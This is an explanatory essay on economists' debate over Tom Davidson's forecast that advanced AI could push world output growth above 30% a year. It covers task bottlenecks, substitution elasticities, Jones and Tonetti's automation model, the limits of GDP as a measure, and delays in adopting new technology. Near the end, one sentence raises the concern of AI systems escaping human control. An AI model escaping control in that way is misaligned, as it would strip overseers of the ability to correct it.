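Davidson's draft focused on whether the labour force grows when output grows. Korinek suggested asking instead which inputs an economy can accumulate and what happens to output when all of them double. If output less than doubles, growth eventually depends on an outside source, as in Solow's model. If it exactly doubles, growth can continue at a steady rate. If it more than doubles, growth accelerates. Davidson wrote that he liked this framing and edited the report to use it.

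The change means economists no longer have to settle the awkward question of whether AI counts as labour or capital. It also gives them a trend to watch. Korinek thought the best use of growth models in forecasting AI was to check whether the economy is moving closer to increasing returns on the inputs it can accumulate. He agreed that people should take seriously the possibility of growth accelerating over periods that matter to humans, even if not for ever.

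An unsigned review, *Comments from reviewer*, comes closer to Davidson's conclusion. The reviewer, who had spent about seven hours on the material, found Davidson's assessment "quite reasonable" and agreed that there was a positive probability of explosive growth "at least for some time". The reviewer also thought that models like Jones's were the most plausible account of past growth, and that it should be straightforward to use them to generate explosive growth from AI.

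A positive probability could still be very small, though. The reviewer's example was also the weaker case, in which AI takes over producing ideas while people still make the objects. Asked whether growth would then exceed 30%, the reviewer answered, in effect, that nobody knows and there is no reason to rule it out.

The reviewer, who was more doubtful about how long such growth could last, assumed that nobody could consume more than $4 billion a year, roughly the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth grew between 2017 and 2018. Starting from average world output of about $23,000 per person, the average person would reach that limit in 46 years at 30% growth, compared with at least 600 years at 2%. After that there might be little reason to produce more. Davidson replied that better technology could keep growth going for longer. The reviewer accepted this, but noted that people with all they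 wanted might prefer more variety, which might not raise measured output.

### How Davidson got to 30%

Davidson went further than these economists by estimating the probability that world output per person would grow by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100.

He began with what he called a virtual worker, AI able to do any task that a top-quality person could do remotely. In many of the models, growth takes a few decades to reach 30% after such AI arrives, as it does in the town. So he asked how likely it was by 2080, and combined three sources:

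| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast, as Davidson adjusted it | 50% | 0.70 |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
| His own earlier estimate from historical analogies | 15% | 0.15 |

The weighted average is 44%, which he rounded to 45%. Cotra's own best guess was 70%.

He then estimated the chance that machines able to replace workers would cause explosive growth. He started at 80%, his confidence in theories that trace growth to new ideas. He raised this to 90% because many other models give the same result, then lowered it to 80% in case none of the models applies to such a different economy. He also allowed a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, which reduced his estimate to 60% (80% × 75%).

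Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%. He added a small chance of explosive growth from some other cause and arrived at about 30%. He warned that on another day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%, and that the only robust claim was that the chance exceeded 10%.

The economists accepted that the models predict accelerating growth under full automation, which bears on the 80% but not the 45%. The 45% is a forecast about technology, based mostly on a colleague's report. The robots in the models can also do physical work, while a virtual worker can't, which leaves a gap between the two figures. Davidson assumed that virtual workers would quickly develop the necessary robots, but said he had not set out his reasons in the report.

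The 25% chance of a bottleneck is Davidson's least supported figure. He said he had done very little research on bottlenecks, and the figure makes a large difference to the answer. Someone who accepts all his other numbers but thinks a bottleneck is 75% likely gets about a 10% chance of explosive growth, which is borderline for the claim he called robust.

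## Would a few tasks that AI does badly hold back the whole economy?

Ben Jones and Dietrich Vollrath, two of the economists who commented on Davidson's report, thought he should have given bottlenecks far more weight than 25%.

Their objection starts from things people already make extremely well. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Ben Jones describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester in 2018. Farming's share of all output has fallen from about half to a couple of percent, and corn is now so cheap that an even better harvester would hardly change GDP.

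His other case is Moore's Law, the exponential improvement in computer chips. The number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year for decades, so one part of the economy has already had explosive growth. But the price of calculations fell just as quickly, and American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. People still pay a lot for electricity, trips across town, window repairs and treatment for broken limbs, because none of these has improved nearly as fast.

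Industries whose productivity rises quickly tend to take a shrinking share of spending, while industries that improve slowly take a growing one. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

### What people buy when some goods get cheap

Vollrath explained the effect through demand. People treat shoes and concerts as complements, so when shoes get cheaper, they buy a few more pairs and spend most of the savings on other things. Economy-wide productivity growth is an average of each product's productivity growth, weighted by how much people spend on it. As spending shifts towards the slowest-improving products, the average falls towards their growth rate.

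Suppose people start by spending half their money on each of two goods, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Productivity grows by 50% a year for good A and by 10% for good B, so overall growth starts at 30%. After ten years, A's price has fallen by a factor of 22 relative to B's, A accounts for 17% of spending, and overall growth is down to 17%. After twenty years, A accounts for 4% of spending and growth is 12%. If B never improved, overall growth would fade towards zero however fast A improved.

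AI would have to improve nearly everything quickly to keep a few tasks from holding back the economy. Vollrath doubted that it could do much for a massage or a restaurant meal, and he suspected that people would start paying extra for things made slowly by hand. He accepted that entirely new products could keep growth high for a while, and that people may always want more health, though not more refrigerators.

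Davidson replied that most of the world is poor. Average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so raising everyone to that level would multiply output by six, which is about seven years of growth at 30%. Vollrath thought this a good counter-argument, though he noted that such fast growth would soon make everyone rich enough for the demand effect to matter. He was sure that the drag would eventually stop productivity growth, but was open to this happening only at 100 or 1,000 times today's level. If the limit comes that late, it gives no strong reason to rule out a decade of explosive growth.

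### What firms can make when some tasks get cheap

The same problem arises inside production. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, output depends on many tasks, which are complements, so growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In simplified form, their production function is

Y = [average of X^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

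Here X is the amount of each task done. When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative. A task done in enormous quantities then adds almost nothing to the average, and the scarcest tasks largely determine the result. X can also stand for a finished good, so Vollrath's argument and this one have the same mathematics.

In their model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Machines' share of income rises when they take over another task and falls as machines multiply and their output gets cheaper. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, these two effects can balance, so that growth is steady and machines' share of income settles at about a third. People end up doing almost none of the tasks, but they still earn the other two thirds because the few tasks they do are the scarce ones.

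Bottlenecks could explain why income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, even with the arrival of electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Each invention may have removed one bottleneck, after which the next one limited growth.

### Half of all tasks, done for nothing

In his exchange with Davidson, Ben Jones quantified the objection with a recent calculation of his. If AI did half of the tasks in the economy and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson answered that output would rise fourfold at an elasticity of 2/3, which he considered standard.

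The fourfold figure comes from the production function. At an elasticity of substitution of 2/3, ρ is −0.5, so each task contributes 1/√X to the average.

- At the start, people do one unit of every task, so the average is 1 and output is 1.
- When AI does an infinite amount of half the tasks, those tasks contribute 0 and the others still contribute 1. The average is 0.5, and output is 0.5^(−2), or 4.
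- If the displaced workers then move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets two units and contributes 1/√2, or 0.71. The average is 0.354, and output is 0.354^(−2), or 8.

Davidson's figure therefore leaves the displaced workers idle. Letting them move doubles output at any elasticity:

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
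|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.37 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 |

Ben Jones's 50% gain in output matches an elasticity of 0.37 if the displaced workers stay idle. If they can move to other tasks, output at least doubles at any elasticity, because twice as many people work on everything that still needs them. Jones didn't say which elasticity he used. He may have used an approximation that works for small parts of the economy, in which the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 equals the share of the economy that AI takes over. For half the economy, the approximation gives 50%, but the exact answer is 100%.

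### How low is the elasticity?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They infer it from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because firms can hand whole tasks to machines when labour becomes expensive, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than the tasks themselves are. Davidson's 2/3 is therefore near the top of the plausible range.

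They also found that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If the elasticity of substitution were above 1, the share should have risen.

This is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below, and the answer to Ben Jones's question triples as the elasticity rises from 0.3 to 2/3. All of these estimates also come from ordinary changes in prices and quantities, and nobody has seen an economy in which half of all tasks became free.

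### A one-off gain can take years to use up

Davidson's main reply was that even if the rise in output were capped, growth could be very fast until output reached the cap. At 30% a year, output rises 50% in eighteen months, fourfold in a little over five years and eightfold in about eight. He thought that top-quality thinking was so scarce today that output could rise a long way before the falling price of that thinking mattered much. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise call the Baumol objection relatively weak, because it still allows "massive transitory gains in output", though they add that many arguments against explosive growth depend on a low elasticity.

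Ben Jones saw no reason for a delay, since prices fall as soon as quantities rise. But he said he found a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. Davidson forecast more than ten years of 30% growth.

Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply output by 13.8. The table shows how many of people's tasks AI would have to take over to raise output that much, if AI became infinitely productive at those tasks and the displaced workers moved to the remaining ones.

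| Elasticity between tasks | Share of tasks AI must take over |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 2/3 | 58% |

Even with strong bottlenecks, AI could cause explosive growth without doing everything. But it would have to take over more than four fifths of human work within about ten years, and become so good at it that its output was no longer a constraint. Other sources of growth would slightly lower the share required.

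Some defenders of explosive growth also say that the bottleneck argument would have wrongly ruled out the Industrial Revolution. Someone in a farming society could have said that spinning machines would never make the economy grow by 3% a year, because people would still have to plough, cart and build by hand. This is a fair point against anyone who treats today's bottlenecks as permanent. But the economy escaped those earlier bottlenecks because machines took over ploughing, carting and building too, one after another over two centuries. Forecasting growth therefore requires knowing how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

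### What seventy years of automation imply

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure that speed. Their paper is still a draft, and they warn on its first page that the numbers may change. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines and people both improve over time, at different rates for different tasks.

To estimate how much work machines had already taken over, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and rate how automated each one was in each decade. Across American business, the automated share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

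In the model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, total factor productivity (TFP) growth in American business would have been at least 87% lower between then and 2023.

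These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halve its automation rate, the gap between how fast machines and people improve shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their January draft called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results.

They then estimate how much infinite productivity would add to GDP today. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 18%. This calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle, as Davidson's did. If they took the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%.

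Chad Jones's later article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* seems to count more work as cognitive. Replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19%, according to a summary of the article by the journal's managing editor on the blog Conversable Economist (*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). The formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2.

### When would growth take off?

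To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Society spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. In the model, ideas get harder to find at about the rate Davidson assumed, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

This model has two versions. In one, AI continues the automation of the past seventy years. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

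| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

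Each version of Jones and Tonetti's model has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people always have to do 3% of them, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If AI continues past trends, these endings look almost identical for the next 75 years, because there will still be plenty of human tasks left to automate. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

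The long-run result turns on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into ideas, automation and more output. If Φ is above 1, each round of feedback is bigger than the last and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

In the version that continues the past, Φ is 0.95. With population growing at 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow at 19% a year, though the economy would take a very long time to get there. At a Φ of 0.90, the answer would be 9%. Jones and Tonetti also give a rough way to calculate Φ from the data:

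Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

This is just below 1 at 1.7% and reaches 1 at 1.75%. Since the 1.7% comes from ChatGPT's reading of history, we can't use the model to determine whether growth would eventually explode if AI continued the historical pattern. The forecast for this century is much more reliable, because the economy changes so slowly whether the value is slightly below or above 1.

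In the computer version, Φ is 2.06 and income becomes infinite after about 40 years. This version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if machines did start improving that fast everywhere. But growth must pass 30% before income becomes infinite, so on these assumptions the economists' own model gives explosive growth before 2060, well within the period Davidson was writing about.

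The figures changed as Jones and Tonetti revised their paper. The January draft put the gain by 2060 at 19% if AI continues past trends, compared with 13% in the March draft. In Jones (2026), the slides for Chad Jones's May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the computer version reaches 13% instead of almost 10%. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a later draft uses an elasticity of 0.2 and reaches 13% growth by 2040. A lower elasticity strengthens bottlenecks, so other parts of the model must have changed to produce faster growth.

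Chad Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he thinks the large gains will be delayed by weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest of the economy. In his working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that growth can accelerate only after the vast majority of these weak links are gone. One of his examples is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after a famous American robot-car race in 2005.

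### Is the past a good guide to AI?

Dominic Coey thinks the model describes past automation well but won't persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), written about the January draft, Coey points out that the model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, and suggests several changes.

One objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas improving all machines together, while companies have every reason to aim research at whatever is holding production back. Chad Jones's own slides support this, since they describe weak links as the source of scarcity and therefore of high returns. But companies had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, and by Jones and Tonetti's figures they still automated only 1.7% of human tasks a year. The objection changes the forecast much only if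 AI makes difficult tasks easier to automate than they were before.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which would do the same tasks as people but whose numbers could grow through investment. The economy would then depend less on human workers, who improve slowly. The model already lets machines fully replace people at any given task, so digital workers would differ in how many tasks they could take over at once. An AI system that learned most office jobs in a few years would break the pattern of gradual automation that Jones and Tonetti measured.

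Other suggestions concern what the model holds fixed or leaves out. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, so new ideas might not keep getting harder to find as quickly as before. The model doesn't treat AI research separately, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own improvement. People and AI may also do a task better together than either does alone, which would raise output on the tasks that hold the economy back.

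Coey hasn't built a model with these features and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier, quoting the economists' saying "It takes a model to beat a model". Coey shows that the forecast could be too low but doesn't estimate by how much.

Bayesian Investor, an investment blogger who had heard Chad Jones speak, makes a bolder prediction of at least 30% growth by 2040. The blogger accepts that tasks are complements but says the elasticity of substitution between them stops mattering once humans no longer do the weak-link tasks. Bayesian Investor attributes the gap with Jones and Tonetti's forecast almost entirely to robots. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slower version implies the 2040s or later.

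Jones and Tonetti disagree most clearly with the blogger about the tasks they expect people to keep for several decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger doubts that growth requires all of these tasks, and expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at the ones it does require.

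The blogger's evidence is mostly about software, including measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showing that AI can complete longer and longer tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they barely capture this progress. But the blogger's case that AI will move from computer work to jobs such as wiring a house depends on a judgement that robots now mainly need more data, computing power and ordinary engineering. If that is right, the historical rate of 1.7% a year is a poor guide to the future, but if robots take decades to master such jobs, the economists' slow acceleration is much more likely.

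Full automation would remove the human bottlenecks, and Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would then explode. In their model, more machines always mean more of whatever the machines make. Ben Jones doubts this holds for everything people want. If cars drive themselves, nobody needs a driver, but more cars won't get passengers across town any faster and may slow traffic. Making travel many times more productive would take a new kind of vehicle. Healing a broken bone and eating a good meal have the same limit. Bayesian Investor also expects some bottlenecks to remain after 2030, mostly limits on things such as energy.

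## Would a transformed economy show up in GDP?

Bottlenecks were only one of Vollrath's reasons for doubting Davidson's forecast. Asked to suppose that AI could replace people at every task, he put the chance of explosive growth at about 20% for productivity and roughly zero for GWP. Korinek and Trammell also think that AI could transform the economy without especially fast growth in measured output.

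### When machines are the customers

Gross domestic product (GDP), the equivalent of GWP for a single country, also counts only final goods and services. Final goods are the things people consume, plus long-lasting capital goods such as ovens and factories. Flour is a final good when a family buys it for its own kitchen, but an intermediate input when a baker buys it. Statisticians leave out the baker's flour because the price of the bread already includes its cost.

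In GDP accounting, a worker's lunch is final consumption, even though the worker also needs it to do the job, while the electricity that runs an AI system doing the same job is an intermediate input. Korinek asked Davidson to imagine the accounts from the perspective of a highly intelligent AI running in the cloud. Its server farm would add to GDP as a capital good, but most of what it used to keep running, such as energy and maintenance, would not. If its demand pushed up the price of energy that people also need, human GDP might even fall.

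He compared this to two islands that trade with each other. Humans on one sell basic goods such as oil, with technology that hardly changes, while AIs on the other sell services, with technology that doubles every year. The humans find the services astonishing but spend only a small part of their income on them, and energy costs them more each year. Suppose AI services take a steady 2% of human spending and double annually, while the humans' consumption of everything else stays the same. Human GDP then grows by about 2% a year and AI GDP by almost 100%, and both rates can continue indefinitely.

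Korinek said one of his central scenarios was an AI takeoff alongside a relatively stagnant human economy. He thought Davidson's question about 30% growth covered an important part of what might happen but left out the possibility that AI would transform the world while human living standards stagnated or fell.

The argument is weakest on investment. In the growth models Davidson used, robots build more robots, and national accounts would count each one as a capital good. A country whose companies doubled their robot production every year would report very fast growth even if households consumed nothing extra. This problem doesn't arise in the two-islands example because the AIs' factories are outside the human economy. In practice, AI systems would have to own property, or the AI economy would have to expand mostly by using up energy and services rather than by building things.

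### Using better ideas to do less

In a July 2023 post on his *Economic Growth Blog*, Vollrath asked whether AI would cause explosive growth. The subtitle was "You don't even need to read this. The answer is No." He argued that people can use a better idea either to make more from the same inputs or to make the same amount from fewer.

His example was a laser weeder, a machine that rolls across a field, recognises weeds and burns them. If AI of this kind made farming ten times as productive, farmers could grow ten times as much food. But the world already grows enough to feed everyone, so they might instead grow the same amount on a tenth of the land. That would free 90% of the world's farmland, a huge gain for the environment, without raising agricultural output.

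Vollrath had made the same argument about work in his review of Davidson's report. If productivity grows by 30% a year and a third of the gain goes to wages, pay doubles about every seven years. Someone who starts work at 21 would then earn about four times as much by 35, even without promotions, and might retire or work 15 hours a week. If people used less labor and machinery, by as much as productivity rose, output would stay the same.

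Davidson replied that robots would be doing the work, so people could stop without reducing output. Vollrath agreed that the economy would probably get there eventually, but thought people might then choose to own fewer machines: "How many robot servants can one family use?" Davidson suggested two kinds of demand that might not run out, and Vollrath accepted both. People always want better health, so they might build vast numbers of robots to do medical research. Countries competing for military advantage might also spend more on weapons as weapons got cheaper.

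The farmland example works because people can eat only so much, but it is harder to extend to the whole economy. When farms needed fewer workers in the past, most of the displaced workers moved to factories and offices, and total output rose. Output would stand still only if people left the spare land, labour and machines idle. Working hours have fallen as countries got richer, but output kept growing. Vollrath's argument does show why forecasting productivity differs from forecasting output, and why he could give the two forecasts such different odds.

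### How much can a person consume?

If people eventually have all they want, there is little reason for output to keep rising. The unsigned reviewer of Davidson's report put the most anyone could consume at $4 billion a year. The world would reach that limit in 46 years at 30% growth, but not for centuries at today's rate. A larger population would delay it only slightly. At 30% growth, 15 billion people, roughly double today's population, would all reach it in under 50 years, and 100 billion in about 56.

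The limit matters much less if 30% growth lasts only about a decade. In ten years, average income would rise from the reviewer's figure of about $23,000 a head to about $318,000, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. Davidson told Ben Jones that some people already consume more than $1 million a year. By his figures, bringing everyone up to that level would raise output a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% growth. Jones answered that this described poor people and countries catching up, which needs a different theory from the one in models of AI and growth.

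Vollrath doubted that the rich were a good guide. Jeff Bezos doesn't own tens of thousands of times as many refrigerators as an ordinary person, and he probably spends much of his money on things that are valuable because they are inefficient, such as hand-spun suits. Vollrath imagined an economy of 99 ordinary people and one Bezos. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units, and each takes two units of inputs. If all 100 consumed like Bezos, consumption would rise 99-fold, but productivity would fall slightly, from 0.502 units of output per unit of input to 0.5. So output can rise sharply without any rise in productivity, and the reverse is also possible.

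### Why new inventions can slow measured growth

Korinek and Vollrath worried about where AI's benefits would go. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that real GDP (GDP adjusted for price changes) can grow more slowly because technology has made people better off.

Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth in output of each good, weighted by its share of spending. This measures prosperity sensibly if everyone has the same tastes and spends the same fraction of their income on each good, however rich they become. Economists call such tastes homothetic, but people's actual tastes differ, since rich people spend a far smaller share of their budgets on basic food than poor people do.

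Trammell imagines an economy that makes only food and produces 5% more of it every year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by only 1% a year. People are better off, because they have the same food and music too. But once quartets take half of all spending, the economy grows by 3% a year instead of 5%. At that rate, measured output would rise 1.8-fold over 20 years, compared with 2.7-fold without quartets. In Trammell's example, people become so well supplied with food that nearly all spending moves to quartets, and growth falls to 1%. If the quartets then disappeared, people would have the same food as in a world that never had them, but real GDP would be lower than in that world.

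Real GDP therefore depends on the order in which things happen. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone arrives in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Adding up real growth year by year could give the two countries different totals. With realistic tastes, you could get any total by choosing the right order of events, so he says that real GDP is "not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, objected that physicists call work a quantity although it depends on the path taken. They disagree mostly about a word, and on either view, real GDP growth between two dates isn't enough to tell how much better off people have become.

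This differs from the more familiar complaint that GDP leaves out free goods. In *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, the Berkeley economist DeLong (2026) expects the main benefit of modern AI to be value that users enjoy without paying for it, which won't raise measured real GDP. He argues that companies offering AI services are largely buying protection for their monopoly profits and attention that they can sell to advertisers. Advertising, like the baker's flour, is an intermediate input. Statisticians could in principle fill this gap by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a free service. Trammell thinks such surveys are worthwhile, but they wouldn't solve the problem of the string quartets.

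His most extreme example has no human bottleneck at all. Anyone can now have unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books instead. Suppose every good goes the same way. Good number 10 becomes free and unlimited in year 10, good number 11 in year 11, and so on, with production of each speeding up as its date approaches. People can get only so much satisfaction from any one good, so they spend all their money on those that are less than a year from becoming free. For a good with a fraction i of a year to go, the model gives

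quantity bought = −ln(i)

share of spending = −4 × i × ln(i)

growth rate = −1 / (i × ln(i))

Multiplying the share by the growth rate gives 4 for every good. Adding up all the goods from i = 0 to i = 1 gives growth of 400% a year. That figure comes from the made-up numbers, but growth stays constant forever, even though the supply of each good in turn becomes infinite. Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the most advanced countries has been so steady since birth rates fell.

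The result depends on new goods growing slowly while people spend heavily on them. That could happen because researchers have to spread themselves over more products, or because makers of an expensive new product learn slowly while sales are low. Neither has to be true in an economy full of robots. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell said it would be "pretty weird" for such effects to keep growth as low as today's indefinitely, but that it wasn't crazy to expect modest measured growth for a while as the world became remarkably different. Full automation raises growth dramatically in the models Trammell and Korinek surveyed, but according to Trammell, economists who study long-run growth nearly always assume homothetic tastes, so their models leave this effect out.

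### What the 30% threshold can test

Trammell has since put odds on how fast real GDP growth could eventually become. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth to no more than ten times its current rate. If nothing does and robots automate everything, his central case is growth a million or more times faster than today's, because some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and he sees no reason why robots should be slower. Even then, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at ten times today's rate or less. Together that makes

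1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Trammell expects AI to bring what will probably be the biggest economic transformation of all time, but puts the chance that growth will ever pass 30% at no more than 50%.

This matters for the reasoning that led Open Philanthropy to study growth. Davidson had treated strong reasons to expect slow growth as reasons to rule out transformative AI, which Cotra had defined by its effect on GWP. But a funder worried about AI systems escaping human control, or making some countries far more powerful than others, would be just as worried even if Korinek's human island grew at 2%. So economists who are confident that growth will stay low have not shown that AI will be harmless, or even that its effects will be small.

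Growth above 30% for a decade would still be strong evidence of a transformation, though not necessarily a good one. Trammell points out that banning string quartets would speed up measured growth and leave everyone worse off. Growth below that threshold would be weaker evidence that no transformation had happened.

Giving up GDP has a drawback for the analysts too, because a forecast that can't be tested against growth figures is harder to disprove. Trammell proposes instead tracking energy use to show how fast humanity is consuming the resources within its reach, and interest rates and the value people place on avoiding death to help show how well off they are. He accepts that GDP growth may be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing.

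In his last reply to Ben Jones, Davidson credited Korinek's review and said he wanted to distinguish growth in human GDP from growth in AI GDP, which would include what AIs and robots consume. He thought AI GDP could plausibly grow by 30% a year for longer than human GDP could. No statistical office publishes AI GDP, and measuring it would first require deciding which of a machine's inputs count as its consumption.

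## Could new technology be adopted fast enough for 30 per cent growth?

Before a new machine is useful, people have to design it, build it, get permission to use it and persuade others to give up what they had before. Growth equations usually omit these delays and count a machine as useful as soon as someone pays for it. Ben Jones thought the delays made 30% growth very unlikely, however capable AI became.

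Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated the same delays in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Clancy, an economist, took the sceptical side although he worked for Open Philanthropy. Besiroglu worked at MIT and Epoch AI, and wrote Epoch's review of explosive growth with Ege Erdil.

### Rebuilding the economy every few years

Jones argued that productivity would double every two and a half years at 30% growth, and that each doubling would almost surely need new equipment. The move from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and pilots, and made stables and coach drivers redundant. He doubted that a society could make an even bigger change almost instantly, even if it knew how.

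By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has about $70 trillion of capital and produces about $20 trillion a year. To grow by 30% with the same ratio of capital to output, it would have to add $21 trillion of capital in one year, more than its entire annual output. Explosive growth therefore requires each dollar of capital to produce far more than it does today.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect cheap AI workers to achieve this. Their estimate, based on a rough guess at how much computation a human brain does, is that the computing needed to replace one worker costs about $15,000. Their growth equation, which ignores wear and tear, is

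growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

where s is the share of output invested and c is the cost of one AI worker in dollars. With a fifth of output invested, growth is 30%.

But the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu put industrial robots, such as those used for spot welding, at about $100,000 each. The same equation would give growth of 7% if every AI worker needed one, and 13% if a robot working round the clock replaced three people. Computing hardware halves in price roughly every two and a half years, and robots should get cheaper too, but the result depends on the price of robots at least as much as on the quality of the AI.

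Factories also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu model this as an average delay between spending money and having working equipment. Their model implies that

growth without the delay = g + g² × delay

where g is the growth rate that the economy actually achieves.

| Average delay | Actual growth, if it would be 30% without the delay | Growth needed without the delay to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|
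| 1 year | 24% | 39% |
| 3 years | 19% | 57% |
| 5 years | 16% | 75% |

They think the delay is probably a few years and can safely be ignored because their other numbers are even more uncertain. That is reasonable if the question is whether growth would speed up a great deal, but less so for a 30% threshold, since a three-year delay would turn 30% growth into 19%.

The best precedent they offer is China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached 15%. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu added that Chinese production of electric cars had at least doubled each year, as had output of AI chips. One industry can grow that fast by drawing workers and materials from other industries, but an entire economy can't.

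Newer work starts from government tables of what each industry buys from every other. *The AI industrial explosion*, a series of posts on LessWrong, uses them to estimate how fast factories could reproduce themselves without human labour. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the same method and estimates that physical output would double about once a year. Both calculations assume that machines already do all the work, so they don't show how long it would take to reach that point.

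### Waiting for experiments

Faster research could in principle shorten all these delays, but research has delays of its own. Jones pointed out that infinitely many theories fit any given set of facts, so scientists need new facts to choose between them. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, research would have to wait until the collider was built. Clancy gave the further examples of diseases that take years to progress and crops that take a season to grow. A robot might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has written down the data it needs.

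Besiroglu replied that a richer world could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. He added that AI could design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. Clancy found this speculative.

Parallel testing helps less when each result decides what to test next. Suppose an engineer has to answer ten yes-or-no questions, each taking a year, and each answer determines the next question. To finish in one year, the engineer would have to test every question that might come up, which takes 1,023 tests instead of ten. With a hundred tests a year, the engineer could answer six questions in the first year and the other four in the second. Spending more on tests can therefore speed up the work a lot, but each further question answered in the same year takes twice as many tests as the one before. Extra spending can't shorten a single test that takes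 ten years, such as a trial of whether a drug prevents a slow disease.

### Who would try to stop it?

Jones expected groups such as pilots and airlines to block change, because they don't want their skills and aircraft to become worthless. He thought that doctors and lawyers would fight to keep their work, and that governments with strong public-sector unions would be unlikely to replace their own staff in the short run. Governments already struggle with displaced workers at ordinary growth rates.

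Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work while a qualified human gave it legal approval. Jones answered that the human would then become the bottleneck. Davidson accepted that politics could cause significant delays.

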